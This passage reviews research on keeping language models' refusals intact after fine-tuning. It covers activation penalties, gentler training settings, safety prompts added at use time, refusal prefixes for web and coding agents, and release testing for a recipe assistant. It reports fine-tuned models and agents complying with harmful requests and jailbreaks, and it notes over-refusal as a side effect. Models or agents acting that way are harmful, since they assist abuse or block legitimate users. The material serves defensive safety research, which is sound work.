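
where $\delta$ is the edit to an activation, $P$ keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first matters for refusal. An edit of (3, 4) then has a penalty of 9, while an edit of (0, 5) is just as large but has no penalty. The model can still learn the task, as long as it does so mostly in other directions.

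The main experiments trained models on 10 harmful examples, but the appendix covers training on harmless data. Each range in the table below spans the rates at which models complied with three sets of harmful requests, none of them part of the training task.

| Model and training data | Harmful rate, LoRA | Harmful rate, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% → 74.3% |
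| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

The reported gains are large for a loss of two to four points of accuracy, but a severity measure in the same tables shows a much smaller improvement. For the maths-trained Llama, 24% to 27% of RefusalGuard's responses still received a top or near-top harmfulness rating, against 40% to 44% with LoRA, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful rate of 5% or less. The reported refusal rates are also just 100% minus the harmful rates, which leaves no room for responses that are neither harmful nor refusals. The benchmarks include no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

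A separate test suggests that the penalty itself helps, rather than the switch from LoRA to editing activations. With $\lambda = 0$, which edits activations without protecting refusal, Llama ended with a harmful rate of 41%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rate was 12% and the usefulness score fell only from 78.1 to 77.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rate was 7% and the score was 74.9. SafeLoRA applies a similar idea to the weights, with mixed results.

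Some methods repair a model after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes one that raises the loss on harmful responses while trying to preserve task performance. The paper reports that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it, which fits the evidence that a few examples can bring refusal back. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no further training.

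### Is the loss of refusal avoidable?

Kim and colleagues argue that special methods are often unnecessary, because poor training settings cause much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches processed before each update. The best settings cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6% without reducing answer quality.

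Their explanation is that it takes a smaller change in the weights to damage refusal than to damage general ability. When they added random noise to the weights, refusal disappeared while answer quality was still falling slowly. Large or erratic updates could have the same effect. He et al. likewise found that smaller batches did more harm when they trained on 100 selected maths problems. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that learning rates above 0.00005 made models more harmful, up to a plateau.

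Kim and colleagues also averaged the weights during training:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights after step $t$, and $\bar{\theta}_t$ is the running average, which is meant to keep the model close to the original. Averaging lowered the harmful rate further, to 2.7%. The equation doesn't explain why, because with $\eta = 0.25$, the setting used for that result, the original weights would make up about a millionth of the average after 10 steps.

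Results from two more models give a less encouraging picture. These are the percentages after training on Dolly with ordinary settings, with the best settings and with averaged weights:

| Model | Plain harmful requests, harmful responses | Jailbreaks, harmful responses | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 / 4.6 / 2.5 | 57.5 / 48.9 / 37.3 | 80.5 / 74.8 / 80.0 |
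| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 / 13.3 / 3.1 | 83.1 / 66.7 / 70.6 | 88.6 / 80.0 / 87.6 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 / 18.3 / 1.5 | 80.0 / 65.7 / 49.4 | 82.9 / 77.6 / 78.6 |

With the best settings, Qwen and Phi still complied with 13% to 18% of plain harmful requests, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell by five to nine percentage points for all three models. Jailbreaks still worked 49% to 67% of the time. The comparison doesn't include the models' rates before training, so it can't show how much of that weakness came from training on Dolly.

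Adjusting the learning rate and batch size can reduce the loss of refusal, but did not prevent it in two studies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* compared eight combinations of the two settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. The share of highly harmful responses was 0.3% before training and between 15.8% and 46.4% after it, depending on the combination. Refusal also fell at a lower learning rate. Hahm and colleagues trained their agents at half the lower of the two rates in that test, with a large batch size of 128 and a single pass through the data, and Llama's refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 32% to 8%.

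The choice of data may matter as much as the settings. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on 15,000 examples from another instruction collection, Orca, left the harmful rate at 0%, which is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusal. But *RefusalGuard* reports harmful rates of 35% to 40% after LoRA training on the related OpenOrca collection, so Orca may not be safe in general.

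Careful settings prevented much of the loss in these experiments, but "largely avoidable" is too strong as a general conclusion. Kim and colleagues trained only on general instructions, so their settings may not work for training on recipes. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also derives theoretical limits on how far a developer can improve a model's ability at a task without losing safety. Finding good settings takes repeated training runs, each followed by a safety test, and the advantage of those settings may shrink with more data, as it did for LoRA and ASAM.

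### Adding a safety prompt only after training

Lyu and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model without a safety prompt, then putting one before every conversation once the model is in use. This requires no change to the data or the training method, but it goes against the usual advice to keep the format the same in training and use.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on school maths problems with three random seeds and tested on 400 direct harmful requests. The safety prompt was the one Meta recommends, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest while staying safe.

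| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Maths accuracy | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt throughout gave the worst result, worse than leaving it out. One likely reason is that every maths problem in training followed the prompt and got an answer, so the model learned to answer whatever came after it. A model fine-tuned without the prompt keeps more of its original response to it.

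The safer combination lowered maths accuracy by 3.4 points, about a quarter of the gain from training. The loss was much larger when the team trained with the wording of the Alpaca prompt. Adding the safety prompt when the model was used then cut the rate of harmful responses from 46.4% to 1.0%, but it also cut maths accuracy from 33.1% to 21.8%, barely above the 20.6% the model scored before training. The method also reduced compliance with the requests that mixed maths and harm, which safety examples had failed to do.

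This method protects refusal only when the prompt is included. A company that hosts its own recipe assistant can put the prompt before every conversation, but someone who downloads the model's weights can leave it out.

### Choosing the first words of an agent's response

Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusal by setting the first words of the response. In their tests, whenever Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a harmful web task before agent training, its response began with "I cannot". After training, the model put most of its probability on opening words that start the task. The team therefore made the trained agents begin every response with "I can't".

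| Llama agent | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, no prefix | 22.4% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Web, "I can't" | 10.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Code, no prefix | 84.3% | 63.4% | 2.6% |
| Code, "I can't" | 46.8% | 48.1% | 11.1% |

The web agent's completion of harmful tasks fell from 76.2% to zero, but the agent also lost more than half of its success on useful tasks. The drop in harmful completions is better evidence than the 100% refusal rate, which partly reflects scoring that counts a response starting with "I can't" as a refusal. The trade-off was worse for the coding agent, which lost nearly half of its success on useful tasks and still completed 48% of the harmful ones.

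Prefix Injection Guard, or PING, searches for an opening that makes an agent refuse only harmful tasks. For the web agents, GPT-4o wrote five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The team tried each candidate $p$ on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks and calculated

$$\text{score}(p) = \text{share of harmless tasks attempted} + \text{share of harmful tasks refused}$$

The best candidate prefixes served as examples for the next round. A prefix that made the agent refuse everything would score 1 out of 2, the same as one that made it refuse nothing. The prefix selected for the Llama web agent was a sentence about helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. It began with a hash sign so that the agent's software would treat it as a comment rather than an action.

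With this prefix, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. Across the three web agents, PING raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points and lowered success on useful tasks by 1.8 points. It also produced more refusals than adding Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt did in every open model. Results for the coding agents varied more. The table also includes WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and responses for harm.

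| Coding agent | Refused, no protection | Refused, WildGuard | Refused, PING | Refused, both | Useful tasks, before → PING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 12% | 36% | 39% | 72% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 33% | 30% | 39% | 85% → 82% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1% | 32% | 64% | 64% | 73% → 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 53% | 73% | 75% | 70% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 27% | 69% | 81% | 84% → 79% |

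PING reduces task performance only slightly, but the protected Llama and Qwen coding agents still failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful tasks. The position of the added text also matters. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini don't let customers set the start of a response, so the researchers added PING's sentence to the end of the user's request, which worked well. When they did the same with the Llama web agent, it refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks.

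### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs | Where the studies tested it beyond the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Harmful requests with good refusals, in varied forms | Harmful requests and, in Bianchi and colleagues' study, harmless lookalikes |
| RefusalGuard | Access to the model's activations, and the original aligned model | Three sets of harmful requests |
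| Gentler settings or averaged weights | Control of training, and several runs if tuning the settings | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts |
| Safety prompt added in use | Control of the text before every conversation | Harmful requests, including some mixed with maths |
| PING | Control of the response's first words, and tasks for choosing them | Only harmful tasks of the agent's own kind |

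All of these methods except adding safety examples work only if the starting model already refuses. If the recipe company starts from a base model, gentle training has no refusal to preserve.

None of the methods is meant to make the assistant decline questions about tax either. For that, the company would need varied examples of the assistant declining harmless requests, or a separate classifier.

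### Testing the recipe assistant before release

Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers put a narrowly trained model through the same trials as a general-purpose chatbot, because narrow training may have turned it into one. For the recipe assistant, the tests should cover at least five kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | Response the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Leek soup | A recipe that works |
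| Harmless and off-topic | Whether a home office is tax-deductible | A polite refusal |
| Harmful and off-topic | How to destroy evidence of a crime | A refusal |
| Harmful, in the form of a recipe | A cake that hides the taste of rat poison | A refusal |
| Harmless but alarming | How to kill a lobster before cooking it | A helpful answer |

The company should score the harmful recipes separately, because general tests might contain none and could miss the problem, as they did for the credit-risk assistant in *SafeTune*. It should also test jailbreaks and conversations that start with recipes and move to another topic.

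The company should give the original model the same tests under the same conditions, and have people read a sample of both models' responses.

Passing a small test is weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. If none of 300 representative harmful requests gets a harmful response, the true rate could be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. With 30 requests, it could be almost 10%. A company also has to test the exact version it plans to release, and test again after any retraining, because Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the results.

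The way a fine-tuned model fails suggests how to fix it. If a cooking assistant gives tax advice but still refuses to help with crimes, it needs better training on which requests are in scope, and more examples of refusing crimes won't help. If it refuses plain requests about poison but gives a recipe for a poisoned cake, the safety examples need to include requests for harmful recipes. If it then refuses harmless questions about lobsters, the company should pair those examples with harmless recipes that use similar words, or use fewer of the harmful examples.
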